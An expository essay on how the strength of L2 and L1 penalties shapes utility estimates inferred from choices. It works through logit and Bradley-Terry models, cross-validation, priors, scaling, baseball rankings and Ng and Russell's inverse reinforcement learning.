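# Choosing the strength of regularisation when inferring utilities from choices

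## Inferring utilities from choices, and why a penalty is added

An option's utility is a number representing how much a person values it. The higher the number, the more likely the person is to pick that option over another. Utilities cannot be measured directly, so researchers infer them from the choices people make in ordinary life, surveys and experiments. Firms and planners use the results to forecast demand for products that do not exist yet, or to judge whether a new road is worth its cost. In the Stanford course slides *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo traces the method from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s to the economist Daniel McFadden, who used it to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system before it was built.

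With plenty of data, the estimated utilities follow from the choices and an assumption about how utilities produce choices, but with little data the estimates can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to penalise large estimates, and someone has to choose how strong the penalty is.

### The logit model

Small and Verhoef (2007), in *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, set out the standard theory. Each option has a systematic utility u, which the researcher computes from measured attributes, plus a random term for everything the researcher did not measure. The person picks the option with the highest total. Since the random terms are unknown, the researcher can predict only a probability. If those terms are independent draws from one particular bell-like curve, the extreme-value distribution, the probability of choosing A over B has a simple form, the logit model:

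P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

When the utilities are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

Most applications calculate u from attributes. The utility of a train journey, for example, might be one constant times its price plus another times its duration, with similar terms for any other attributes. Each constant is a utility weight, the change in utility from one more unit of its attribute.

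The Bradley-Terry model (1952) gives each item a single utility without using attributes. It suits taste tests and sports leagues, where the aim is to find which item is better and by how much. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, presents it as one of a family that includes the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one and gives much the same answers in practice.

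Only the difference u(A) − u(B) enters the formula. Adding ten to every utility changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary and analysts fix it by convention, such as by making the utilities sum to zero. The unit is also arbitrary. Small and Verhoef point out that doubling the spread of the random terms has the same effect on choices as halving all the systematic utilities, and the logit model sets the unit by fixing that spread. A utility weight therefore measures how much an attribute matters relative to the noise in the person's choices. Someone with large weights on every attribute may care intensely about them or may just choose consistently.

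### When the best estimate is infinite

To estimate the utilities, the analyst asks which values would have made the observed choices most probable. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all the choices, of the log of the probability that the model gave to the option the person took:

ℓ = Σ log P(option chosen)

Maximum likelihood picks the utilities that maximise ℓ. If a person chooses A over B 7 times out of 10, the estimated utility gap between A and B is log(7/3), or about 0.85, because that gap makes the model's probability of choosing A equal to 70%. When utility is linear in the weights, any local maximum of the logit log-likelihood is also a global maximum, so an algorithm that finds one has found the highest value.

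Suppose the person takes A five times out of five. The log-likelihood is −1.57 for a gap of 1, −0.63 for a gap of 2, and −0.03 for a gap of 5. It keeps rising towards zero as the gap grows but never reaches zero at any finite gap, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is infinite. Glickman, who uses the same five-out-of-five record for two players, accepts the infinite estimate as a faithful summary of the likelihood but not as a sensible prediction, because five games do not justify a probability of exactly one.

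Attribute weights have the same problem. In Small and Verhoef's example, a researcher predicts car ownership and includes a marker for high income. If every high-income household in the sample happens to own a car, the weight on that marker grows without limit. Yet 1.5% of the highest-income households in the United States owned no car in 2001. A larger sample would have included some of them, and the weight would have been finite.

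In 1957, L. R. Ford Jr. published a proof of the exact condition for finite estimates in the Bradley-Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000) state this condition in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*: finite estimates exist if and only if the items cannot be divided into two groups such that one group won every comparison with the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives an equivalent condition using a graph with an arrow from one item to another whenever someone preferred the first at least once. The estimates are finite, and unique once the zero point is fixed, if a path of arrows leads from every item to every other.

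If, among three items, A is preferred to B once, B to C once, and C to A once, the preferences form a loop and the estimated utilities are all finite. Without the last comparison, A has won every comparison it took part in, so its estimated utility goes to infinity. If two groups of items are never compared with each other, the gap between their utilities can take any value without changing the fit. Glickman notes that such gaps occur regularly in preference studies with sparse designs and in online rankings that keep admitting new items.

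Butler and Whelan also treat Bradley-Terry as a special case of logistic regression, which extends the condition to attribute weights. The problem, called separation, occurs when changing the weights in some direction favours the chosen option in at least one choice and never counts against it in the others. The fit then keeps improving however far the weights move in that direction.

### The penalty and its strength

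The remedy is to subtract something from the log-likelihood that grows with the weights. For weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the two common versions are

L2 (ridge): ℓ(w) − (λ/2) Σ wₖ²

L1 (lasso): ℓ(w) − λ Σ |wₖ|

The estimate is the set of weights that maximises the whole expression. The penalty strength λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily large weights count against a fit, and λ = 0 gives maximum likelihood. The L2 penalty pulls every weight toward zero, while the L1 penalty also sets some weights to exactly zero.

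The L2 version follows Varin and Firth's *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024). Publications define λ differently, so a value copied from one to another can be wrong by a large factor. Glickman leaves out the ½, so his λ is half the one here. *Identifying the post-pandemic determinants of low performing students in Latin America* (2025) fits an L1-penalised logit model to school data and divides the log-likelihood by the number of observations. It lists its four candidate settings (10, 50, 100 and 200) as values of C, the inverse of the strength, so a larger number means a weaker penalty. In Glickman's application to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, the software reported a ridge strength of 0.01. The software averages the log-likelihood over games, so the same penalty is about 24 in the units used here.

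A penalty clearly helps when data are scarce. Varin and Firth simulated tournaments between items of known strength, fitted the models to the early rounds and predicted the rest. With 20 items and few comparisons, unpenalised maximum likelihood predicted worse than a forecast that treated all items as equally strong. Their ridge estimates predicted better than maximum likelihood, with the largest improvement where data were scarcest.

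Still, the penalty has to supply what the choices leave out. For the person who took A five times out of five, the choices determine that A has the higher estimated utility, but the size of the gap depends largely on the penalty strength, λ. In a Bradley-Terry model with an L2 penalty, the estimated gap is 1.6 at λ = 1, which makes the probability of choosing A next time 84%. At λ = 0.1, the gap is 3.4 and the probability is 97%.

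Penalties also help choose among explanations that fit equally well. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that infers a reward function (the field's counterpart of utility) from an agent's behaviour. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, narrowed the set of candidate reward functions partly with an L1 penalty. Infinite estimates do not arise in that setting, but the analyst still has to choose the penalty's coefficient.

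### Choosing λ by prediction

An analyst cannot choose λ by how well the model fits the data used to estimate the weights. Any penalty moves the weights away from the values that maximise the log-likelihood, so the best fit to those data is always at λ = 0.

Cross-validation avoids this problem by scoring each λ on choices that the fit did not use. The analyst randomly divides the data into k equal parts, called folds, where k is often 5 or 10. For each candidate λ, the analyst fits the weights to all the folds but one, scores the model by the probabilities it assigns to the choices in the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The analyst then adds up the scores for each λ, keeps the λ with the best total, and refits the model to all the data. When each fold is a single choice, the procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

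*Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) defines the procedure for any measure of error. The procedure predicts each observation from a fit that excluded it, and the average error of these predictions estimates the expected error on new observations from the same source. For utilities, the estimate therefore applies to new choices of the same kinds, in the same proportions.

The natural score for choice data is the held-out log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logs of the probabilities that the fitted model assigned to the held-out choices. Glickman specifies the ordinary log-likelihood here, without the penalty, which is used only in fitting. A choice to which the model assigned a probability of 0.9 adds −0.11 to the score, a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds −4.6. Confident mistakes therefore lower the score the most. An infinite utility gap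 assigns a probability of 1 to one option, so a single contrary choice in the held-out fold makes the score minus infinity.

A cruder score is the percentage of choices predicted correctly, where the prediction is the option with the highest probability. *Basic inference and validation in discrete choice modeling* (Parady, 2020) illustrates how much information this discards with three models that predict the same choice among three options. They give the chosen option probabilities of 0.34, 0.50 and 0.90. All three predictions count as correct, although the first is barely better than a guess, and only the log-likelihood reflects the difference.

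How often researchers run such checks depends on the field. Parady reviewed 226 transport articles with David Ory and Joan Walker, and found that 92% gave a measure of fit and 64.6% drew some inference of use to policy, but only 18.1% reported any validation measure. In machine learning, by contrast, cross-validation is the norm. Parady wants transport researchers to adopt it, including those who say they only want to learn about travel behaviour, because an overfitted model is a poor guide to behaviour too. That is fair, but it does not follow that the λ with the best predictive score also gives the best weights.

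### Trade-off ratios

Researchers who are interested in the weights themselves usually want trade-off ratios. A trade-off ratio is one utility weight divided by another, and it gives the rate at which a person would exchange one attribute for the other while staying equally well off. Small and Verhoef say such ratios are often the most economically meaningful results of a choice model. The arbitrary unit of utility cancels in the division, so doubling every weight leaves each ratio unchanged.

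Their main example is the value of travel time, the money a traveller would give up to save an hour, which planners need when they decide whether a faster road is worth its cost. Parady's slides show the arithmetic with a commuting model adapted from a 1985 textbook by Moshe Ben-Akiva and Steven Lerman. The weight on a minute in the vehicle is −0.0089 and the weight on a cent of driving cost is −0.0115. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.77 cents a minute, or about 46 cents an hour at the prices of the time. A minute outside the vehicle has a weight of −0.0308, which makes that time worth about $1.61 an hour.

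These figures are based on 1,476 observations, but the standard error of the in-vehicle weight is still 0.0063, about 70% of the weight itself. A ratio of two weights is only as reliable as the less reliable weight. If a penalty shrinks one weight by a larger fraction than the other, the ratio changes even though the person's choices have not.

### A small data set: price and safety

An invented example small enough to work by hand contains most of the difficulty. One person makes 102 choices between pairs of options. In 100 of them the two options differ only in price, always by the same amount, and the person takes the cheaper one 80 times. In the other 2 the options differ only in safety, again by a fixed amount, and the person takes the safer one both times. The model has one weight for each attribute. Count each fixed difference as one unit, with positive weights for cheaper and for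 safer, and write σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The log-likelihood is

ℓ = 80 log σ(w_price) + 20 log(1 − σ(w_price)) + 2 log σ(w_safety)

The maximum likelihood estimate of the price weight is finite, at log(80/20), or 1.39, with a standard error of 0.25. The estimate of the safety weight is infinite because of separation, which makes the trade-off ratio of safety to price infinite too. Taken literally, this means the person would pay any sum for one unit of safety. The evidence for this is two choices, and someone who didn't care about safety and flipped a coin each time would make the same two choices one time in four.

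The percentage of correct predictions doesn't help determine the size of the safety weight, because any two positive weights predict the same 82 of the 102 choices. The log-likelihood does depend on the safety weight, but only through the last of its three terms, which rises from −1.39 when the weight is zero toward 0 as the weight grows. The price choices contribute −50 even at their best fit.

Either kind of penalty makes the safety weight finite, but its size then depends heavily on λ. The two weights are separate in the log-likelihood and are linked only by the λ they share in the penalty, and 100 of the 102 choices available for judging that λ are about price. What should λ be if we want to learn how much this person cares about safety and about price, as well as predict their next choice?

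## L2 penalties and shrinkage toward indifference

Under an L2 penalty, changing only λ can produce almost any estimate of what the person would pay for safety, even though the price-and-safety data remain the same 102 choices. This follows from the equation that determines each fitted weight.

### The equation for one weight

Suppose an attribute is at stake in n choices and the person chooses in its favour k times. The terms of the penalised log-likelihood that contain its weight w are

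k log σ(w) + (n − k) log(1 − σ(w)) − (λ/2)w²

The slope of log σ(w) is 1 − σ(w), and the slope of log(1 − σ(w)) is −σ(w). The three terms together therefore have the slope k − n·σ(w) − λw, and the fitted weight is the value of w at which this slope is zero:

k − n·σ(w) = λw

Here n·σ(w) is the number of favourable choices that the fitted model predicts. At λ = 0 the prediction equals the actual count. With a penalty, the prediction is λw choices closer to an even split than the actual count is. The left side of the equation falls as w grows and the right side rises, so for any λ above zero the two sides are equal at exactly one finite weight, even if the person chose the same way every time.

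For price, k is 80 and n is 100. For safety, both are 2. The equation has no solution in closed form, but a computer solves it in a few steps:

| λ | Price weight | Safety weight | Safety ÷ price | Predicted chance of cheaper option | Predicted chance of safer option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 3.91 | 2.8 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 2.13 | 1.5 | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 79% | 66% |
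| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 71% | 52% |

The fit at λ = 0.01 implies that the person would give up 2.8 units of price for one unit of safety, while the fit at λ = 10 implies about a tenth of a unit. A planner who used the first fit would spend roughly 27 times as much on safety as one who used the second.

Dividing the equation by n shows why the two weights shrink so differently:

k/n − σ(w) = (λ/n)w

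The shrinkage depends on λ/n, the penalty per choice. At λ = 1, λ/n is 0.01 for price and 0.5 for safety, so the same λ is fifty times as strong for safety. A value that is rarely at stake in the data shrinks the most, however much the person cares about it.

The two weights differ partly because the success rates differ, with 80 out of 100 for price and 2 out of 2 for safety. To isolate the effect of n, suppose the person had faced ten safety choices and taken the safer option in eight. Both attributes would then have a success rate of 80%, and maximum likelihood would give them equal weights. With the penalty at λ = 1, the weights are 1.31 for price and 0.90 for safety, so the trade-off ratio is 0.69 instead of 1.

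In the original data, very strong penalties bring each weight close to (k − n/2)/λ, the margin over an even split divided by λ. The margins are 30 for price and 1 for safety, so the ratio of the safety weight to the price weight approaches 1/30. As λ falls toward zero, the safety weight grows without limit, but slowly. Cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 1.8 to it. An analyst can therefore get any ratio above 1/30 by choosing λ.

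### The penalty as a prior

An analyst can judge a value of λ by translating it into a belief about the person. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible weight before seeing any choices, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior. The log of a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ is, up to a constant, the L2 penalty −(λ/2)w². The penalised estimate is therefore the peak of the posterior. Varin and Firth state this equivalence for paired comparisons, and treat the normal shape as a working assumption.

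At λ = 1 the prior has a standard deviation of 1. It gives a 95% probability that the weight lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so the person picks the favoured side between 12% and 88% of the time. At λ = 10 that range narrows to 35% to 65%. The observed price rate of 80% then implies a weight more than four standard deviations from the centre of the prior, so anyone who chose λ = 10 because they believed this range should have dropped that value after seeing the price data.

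A tiny λ also makes a strong assumption about how consistently people choose. At λ = 0.01, the prior has a standard deviation of 10 and gives a 65% probability that the person would choose the same way more than 99 times in 100.

The Bayesian reading also measures the uncertainty in each fitted weight. At λ = 1, a normal approximation to the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.24 for the price weight and 0.83 for the safety weight. The safety weight's standard deviation was 1 before the two safety choices, so they reduced it only slightly. The safety estimate of 0.67 therefore depends heavily on the prior, and reporting it without its standard deviation overstates what two choices can establish.

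### The penalty as invented choices

Glickman explains shrinkage without probability theory. He adds invented games to the data, giving each competitor δ wins and δ losses against every other, where δ can be a fraction. For a pair with win probability p, this adds δ log(p(1 − p)) to the log-likelihood. This term is largest at p = ½, so it pulls the two competitors' estimated strengths together.

For a small utility gap d, the term is close to a constant minus δd²/4. If there are J competitors and their utilities sum to zero, the squared gaps over all pairs add up to J times the sum of the squared utilities. The invented games therefore act like a ridge penalty with

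λ ≈ δJ/4

Glickman's ridge penalty has no factor of ½, so in the convention used here the result is δJ/2.

The same reasoning applies to a single attribute weight. Adding m choices for the attribute and m against it adds a penalty of about mw²/4, which matches (λ/2)w² when m = 2λ. Blagus and Goeman (2020), in *Mean squared error of ridge estimators in logistic regression*, derive this rule for a model with a separate weight for each category of observation, which is the form of the price-and-safety model. They point out that λ = 1 reproduces the Agresti–Coull estimator of a single proportion, which adds two successes and two failures.

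At λ = 1, the penalty has about the same effect as adding two invented choices each way for each attribute. The safety record changes from 2–0 to 4–2, which gives a weight of log(4/2), or 0.69, against the exact 0.67. The price record changes from 80–20 to 82–22, which gives 1.32, against the exact 1.31. At λ = 10, the penalty adds twenty invented choices each way, so the safety weight is based on two real choices and forty invented ones.

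The invented-choice rule and the ridge penalty stop matching when weights are large. At λ = 0.01, the invented-choice rule gives a safety weight of 4.6 and the ridge penalty gives 3.9. The ridge penalty shrinks large weights more because it grows with the square of the weight, while the penalty for contradicting invented choices grows roughly in proportion to the weight.

In Glickman's full-season 2025 baseball data, the estimated gap in strength between the best team, the Milwaukee Brewers, and the worst, the Colorado Rockies, is 1.365 without a penalty, which gives Milwaukee an 80% chance of beating Colorado on neutral ground. A ridge penalty, with its strength set by cross-validation, reduces the gap to 0.820 and the chance to 69%.

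He also fitted two versions with invented games. In one, each team plays a "phantom" opponent of average strength, and cross-validation selected the equivalent of 40 wins and 40 losses per team, on top of 162 real games. This gives a gap of 0.887. In the other, δ is about 1.26 for every pair, which adds 73 games per team and gives a gap of 0.907. Expressing the penalty as games lets a sports fan argue about its strength. They could question whether a whole season is such weak evidence that about half as many invented draws should be added to it.

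Since every team plays the same number of games, the penalty shrinks all their estimated strengths by similar fractions. For the teams in Glickman's table that are well away from the average, the ridge estimates are 59% to 66% of the unpenalised ones. The order hardly changes, although Philadelphia overtakes Toronto for second place. The data on price and safety are not balanced in this way. At λ = 1, the price weight is 94% of its unpenalised value, while the safety weight falls from infinity to 0.67.

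### Less caring or more noise

Even uniform shrinkage has a drawback, because it makes the predicted choices noisier. Suppose a penalty multiplies all of a person's weights by 0.6, roughly as in the baseball data. Since the weights are measured relative to the noise, the fitted model then gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a model with the original weights and 1.67 times as much noise.

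A strong penalty is therefore a third possible explanation for small fitted weights, besides weak preferences and erratic choices. Trade-off ratios stay the same if every weight shrinks by the same fraction, but comparisons between people are distorted. If two people both take the cheaper option 80% of the time, one in a survey of 100 questions and the other in a survey of 10, their price weights at λ = 1 are 1.31 and 0.90. The second person looks less sensitive to price, or more careless, only because their survey was shorter.

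The penalty also makes the estimates depend on the unit of utility, which is otherwise arbitrary. If an analyst sets the noise scale at 2 instead of 1, the weights that fit the same choices double. Their L2 penalty is then four times as large, so the same λ shrinks the estimated preferences more.

Noise can have its own parameter. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fixes the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and of the best at 1, then multiplies the utilities by the person's sensitivity, a separate number that is free to vary. The analyst then has to estimate the noise rather than assume it. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) found, in simulations with 50 to 5,000 comparisons, that the error in the utilities fell toward zero as comparisons accumulated, provided the fit also estimated the noise scale. When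 the fit instead fixed the noise scale at a wrong value, either 1 or 100, the error depended heavily on which value it used.

Separating the two parameters this way shows whether a penalty acts on the noise or on the relative values of the outcomes, which is unclear when the penalty is on ordinary logit weights. It still doesn't reveal how strongly a person cares in absolute terms, because the analyst chooses the endpoints 0 and 1.

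### Dependence on units

A change of units can move the trade-off ratio as much as a change of λ. Suppose the fixed difference in safety, which has so far counted as one unit, is ten points on a crash-test score. If the analyst records safety in points instead, the weight per point is a tenth of the weight per difference and its square is a hundredth, which makes the penalty on safety a hundred times weaker. At λ = 1, the safety weight, converted back to the full difference, rises from 0.67 to 3.91, and the ratio of safety to price rises from 0.52 to 3.0. Without a penalty, the change of units would not affect the converted weights.

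The usual remedy is to standardise each attribute by dividing it by its standard deviation in the data before fitting. Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues (2021) do this in *To tune or not to tune*, a study of ridge logistic regression in small data sets, because the ridge penalty is sensitive to the scale of the attributes. Standardising makes the choice between points and full differences irrelevant, but the result still depends on the decision to standardise.

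Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, work out the effect for attributes that are either present or absent. They study linear regression, where the algebra is simpler than in a logit model. If a fraction q of the n observations have the attribute, and there is no noise and no correlation between attributes, unscaled ridge regression keeps this share of the true weight:

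n·q(1 − q) / (n·q(1 − q) + λ)

With 1,000 observations and λ = 10, an attribute present half the time keeps 96% of its weight, and one present 1% of the time keeps 50%. Dividing each attribute by its standard deviation changes the share to n/(n + λ) for both, where n is the number of observations, but the estimates for the rare attribute then vary more from sample to sample.

The price-and-safety data can be rescaled in a similar way. The two options differ in safety in only 2 of the 102 choices, so the root-mean-square safety difference across the whole data set is 0.14, against 0.99 for price. Dividing by these numbers makes the penalty per choice equal for the two attributes. At λ = 1 the price weight is still 1.31, but the safety weight, converted back to the original units, is 3.4, or 2.6 times the price weight. As before, the rescaling removes the bias against the rarely tested value,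 but it also lets two choices support the conclusion that safety matters more than twice as much as price.

Neither version is simply correct. Larsson and Wallin argue that a choice of scaling builds in a belief about how heavily to penalise different kinds of attributes relative to one another. Standardising also makes the prior on the weight per dollar depend on which prices the survey included, although an analyst's belief about a person's attitude to a dollar shouldn't depend on that. If a survey doubles the spread of its prices, the standard deviation of price doubles and the implied prior becomes half as wide.

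### Zero as a claim about the person

An attribute weight of zero means that the person doesn't care about the attribute at all, so shrinking weights toward zero builds in an opinion about the person, even though zero can look like the absence of one. A prior centred at zero gives equal probability to a preference for safer cars and a preference for more dangerous ones. Few people would accept that as a description of car buyers, and researchers usually include price and safety in a survey because they expect people to care about them.

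The meaning of zero depends on the model. In Glickman's baseball fit, team strengths centre on zero, so zero represents an average team. If a team has a short or unusual record, it is a sensible guess that its strength is closer to the average. Moving a safety weight toward zero is different, because zero then means total indifference to safety, which isn't an average of anything the analyst has observed.

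In medical research, an analyst may screen many candidate risk factors and expect most of them to have little effect, so zero is often a good guess for each effect. Shrinking toward zero makes less sense for a few attributes chosen for their importance.

Blagus and Goeman compare penalties that pull predicted probabilities toward one half with penalties that pull them toward a mean shared by all the categories. They don't recommend one over the other, arguing that the target should be "driven by content rather than by a statistical argument". An analyst with data on other people could, for example, shrink toward the average weights in the population.

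### When shrinkage makes the weights more accurate

Despite these objections, when data are limited, a biased estimate can be closer to the truth on average than an unbiased one that varies widely. In *Ridge Estimators in Logistic Regression*, le Cessie and van Houwelingen (1992) proposed ridge penalties for this reason, to improve the parameter estimates as well as the predictions.

The argument is easiest to follow for one weight with a fairly large sample. Let I be the information in the data about the weight, which for the logit model here is n·σ(w)(1 − σ(w)). The maximum likelihood estimate has a variance of about 1/I. The penalty multiplies that estimate by roughly I/(I + λ), which reduces the variance but adds a bias toward zero. The expected squared error becomes

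(I + λ²w²) / (I + λ)²

where w is the true weight. A little shrinkage always lowers this error, because for small λ the variance falls in proportion to λ while the squared bias grows only with λ². The error is smallest at λ = 1/w², and it is certain to be below the unpenalised error as long as λ is less than 2/w².

Blagus and Goeman prove that, with several weights and a large sample, the penalty lowers the expected squared error of every weight and every weighted sum of the weights if λ is less than 2 divided by the sum of the squared true weights. A trade-off ratio isn't a weighted sum, so it gets the same benefit only when the errors are small enough for it to behave almost like one. With two safety choices, the errors are too large for that.

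The condition depends on the true weights, which the analyst doesn't know. If the true price weight is 1.39 and the true safety weight is 1, the limit is λ = 0.68. If the true safety weight is 4, the limit is 0.11. People with strong, consistent preferences have large weights, so the limit on λ is lowest for them.

With only two choices about safety, the large-sample formula is unreliable, but the exact calculation is easy. The record can only be 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2. Maximum likelihood gives an infinite weight in the first and last cases, so its expected squared error is infinite whatever the truth, and any penalty at all beats it. That is a very low bar. A more useful question is which penalty does best, and the answer changes with the true safety weight:

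| True safety weight | Error at λ = 0.01 | Error at λ = 0.1 | Error at λ = 1 | Error at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 4.0 | 11.2 | 15.3 |

The entries are expected squared errors in the safety weight. For someone indifferent to safety, λ = 10 gives almost no error. For someone whose true weight is 4, λ = 10 is the worst of the four values and λ = 0.01 is the best. To choose λ well, the analyst needs to know roughly how much the person cares about safety, which is what the study was meant to measure.

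Outside knowledge of roughly how large the weights are can help in choosing λ. Šinkovec and colleagues simulated 88 kinds of data set, with 100 to 1,000 observations each, and measured the error in one regression weight. Ridge regression was accurate in all of them when λ was fixed in advance at 2, but often far off when λ was tuned on the same data. The fixed value had an advantage because λ = 2 corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the true standardised weights all lay between 0 and 0.83. The simulation did not test much stronger preferences.

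Blagus and Goeman found the same dependence when they measured error in the predicted probabilities. For every fixed penalty, however weak, there are true probabilities for which it does worse than no penalty. With λ = ¼, which is equivalent to adding half an invented choice each way, the penalty is sure to help if all the true probabilities lie between about 9% and 91%. They also compared penalties for predicting urinary tract infection from contraceptive use, using data from 239 college women. A small λ improved slightly on maximum likelihood, but the losses from a large λ were much greater than the gains from a small one.

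## L1 penalties and utilities with exact zeros

An L2 penalty gives an attribute a weight of exactly zero only if the evidence for and against it balances perfectly. An L1 penalty sets weights to exactly zero much more readily. At λ = 1, it sets the safety weight to zero even though the person took the safer option both times.

### The rule for zeros

Take an attribute that was at stake in n choices, k of which went in its favour. With an L1 penalty, the terms that contain its weight are

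k log σ(w) + (n − k) log(1 − σ(w)) − λ|w|

At w = 0 the log-likelihood has a slope of k − n/2, which is the margin over an even split. Moving the weight away from zero costs λ per unit in either direction. The slope of the log-likelihood only gets smaller as the weight moves the way the choices favour, so if the margin is no larger than λ to begin with, the gain never covers the cost and the weight stays at zero. If the margin is larger than λ, the weight grows until the slope has fallen to λ. For an attribute that the choices favour, this happens at

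k − n·σ(w) = λ, or w = log((k − λ) / (n − k + λ))

The L1-penalised estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate for a record in which λ of the favourable choices had gone the other way. At λ = 1, the price record changes from 80–20 to 79–21, which gives a weight of 1.32. The safety record changes from 2–0 to 1–1, which gives a weight of zero.

| λ | Price weight | Safety weight | Safety ÷ price | Predicted chance of safer option |
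|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 5.29 | 3.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 2.94 | 2.1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The slopes at zero are 30 for price and 1 for safety, so the price weight stays nonzero until λ reaches 30, and the safety weight only until λ reaches 1. An L2 penalty has no such cut-off because its gradient, λw, approaches zero as the weight does.

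When several attributes differ within the same choice, the rule still holds if the slope is measured with the other weights at their fitted values. Each choice adds to the slope the chosen option's lead on the attribute, multiplied by the model's probability for the rejected option.

The slope counts choices, so a zero weight can reflect the survey more than the person. With two safety questions, the margin can't exceed 1, so at λ = 1 the safety weight is zero whatever the person answers. With a third question, the weight would be 0.69 if all three answers favoured safety. If someone is indifferent to an attribute and flips a coin in 100 choices about it, the margin exceeds 1 about three times in four, and the attribute gets a nonzero weight at the same λ.

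The choice of units also affects whether an L1 penalty sets a weight to zero. If the analyst records safety in points, with ten points equal to the fixed difference, the slope at zero becomes 10. At λ = 1, the safety weight is then 2.94 per full difference instead of zero.

### Caring a little or not at all

At λ = 1, the L2 fit gives safety a weight of 0.67, which describes someone who cares a little about safety. A planner who used this fit would give up about half a unit of price for a unit of safety. The L1 fit to the same two choices gives safety a weight of zero, which describes someone who doesn't care about it, so the planner would give up nothing.

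The L1 penalty also corresponds to a prior, as Zou and Hastie (2005) point out in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. This prior is the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The peak makes an estimate of zero likely, but the distribution is continuous, so it gives zero probability to the weight being exactly zero. An analyst who takes this prior seriously can't believe that the person is completely indifferent, even when the fitted weight is zero.

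At λ = 1, the full posterior for the safety weight peaks at zero, but it gives an 81% probability that the person prefers safer options, and the average weight is 1.05. From the same prior and the same two choices, an analyst could therefore report that the person doesn't care about safety, using the peak, or that they probably care about it about as much as about price, using the average. The average summarises the evidence better, although it also depends heavily on the prior.

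L1 penalties also distort the trade-off ratios between the weights that stay nonzero. For linear regression with uncorrelated attributes, Zou and Hastie show that ridge divides every weight by the same factor, while the lasso subtracts the same amount from each, stopping at zero, and so removes a larger share of small weights. The logit model behaves in much the same way. Suppose a person faces 100 choices about each of two attributes, and picks the option with the attribute 80 times for the first and 60 times for the second. Maximum likelihood makes the first weight 3.4 times the second. An L2 penalty of λ = 5 lowers the ratio only to 3.2, but an L1 penalty of λ = 5 raises it to 5.5. Even when the data are perfectly balanced, the L1 penalty exaggerates how much more the person values the first attribute than the second.

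### Ng and Russell's penalty

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell used an L1 penalty for a different reason in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they set out inverse reinforcement learning. Their agent moves among a finite number of states. Each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, and each state i has an unknown reward Rᵢ. The agent maximises its total reward, discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. In the simplest case, the analyst knows which action the agent takes in every state and assumes that this policy is optimal.

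Let V(a, i) be the value the agent can expect from its next state onwards if it takes action a in state i and then returns to its usual policy. In matrix form this is Pₐ(i)(I − γP)⁻¹R, where Pₐ(i) lists the probabilities of the next state and P holds the transition probabilities under the usual policy. Writing a* for the usual action in each state, Ng and Russell's problem is to

maximise Σᵢ minₐ [V(a*, i) − V(a, i)] − λ Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

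subject to V(a*, i) ≥ V(a, i) for every state i and every other action a, and |Rᵢ| ≤ Rmax

The minimum is over the actions other than a*. The constraints require the observed actions to be optimal under the reward. The first part of the objective favours rewards that make each observed action much better than the next best one, and the second favours rewards that are small and nonzero in only a few states. The objective and constraints are linear or can be made linear with extra variables, so a standard linear-programming solver finds the answer.

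The all-zero reward satisfies all the constraints because it makes any behaviour optimal. Skanda Vaidyanath's review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one doesn't help much, because this rules out zero itself but not rewards arbitrarily close to it. Ng and Russell therefore relied on the objective instead. They found that as the penalty weight λ rises past a threshold, λ₀, the fitted reward jumps from well away from zero to zero everywhere. They suggested setting λ just below λ₀ to get the simplest reward that still explains some of the behaviour.

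A small example shows how the rule works. Someone can go each day to a park, a library or a café, from wherever they were the day before, and always goes to the café. In each of the three states, the café's lead over the next best choice is R_café minus the larger of R_park and R_library, so the objective is

3(R_café − max(R_park, R_library)) − λ(|R_café| + |R_park| + |R_library|)

Raising the café's reward by one unit gains 3 and adds λ to the penalty. Lowering both the other rewards by one unit gains 3 and adds 2λ. If λ is below 1.5, both changes gain more than they add to the penalty, so the café gets the maximum reward and the other two places get the minimum. Between 1.5 and 3, only the first change does, so the café gets the maximum and the others get zero. Above 3, all the rewards are zero, so λ₀ is 3.

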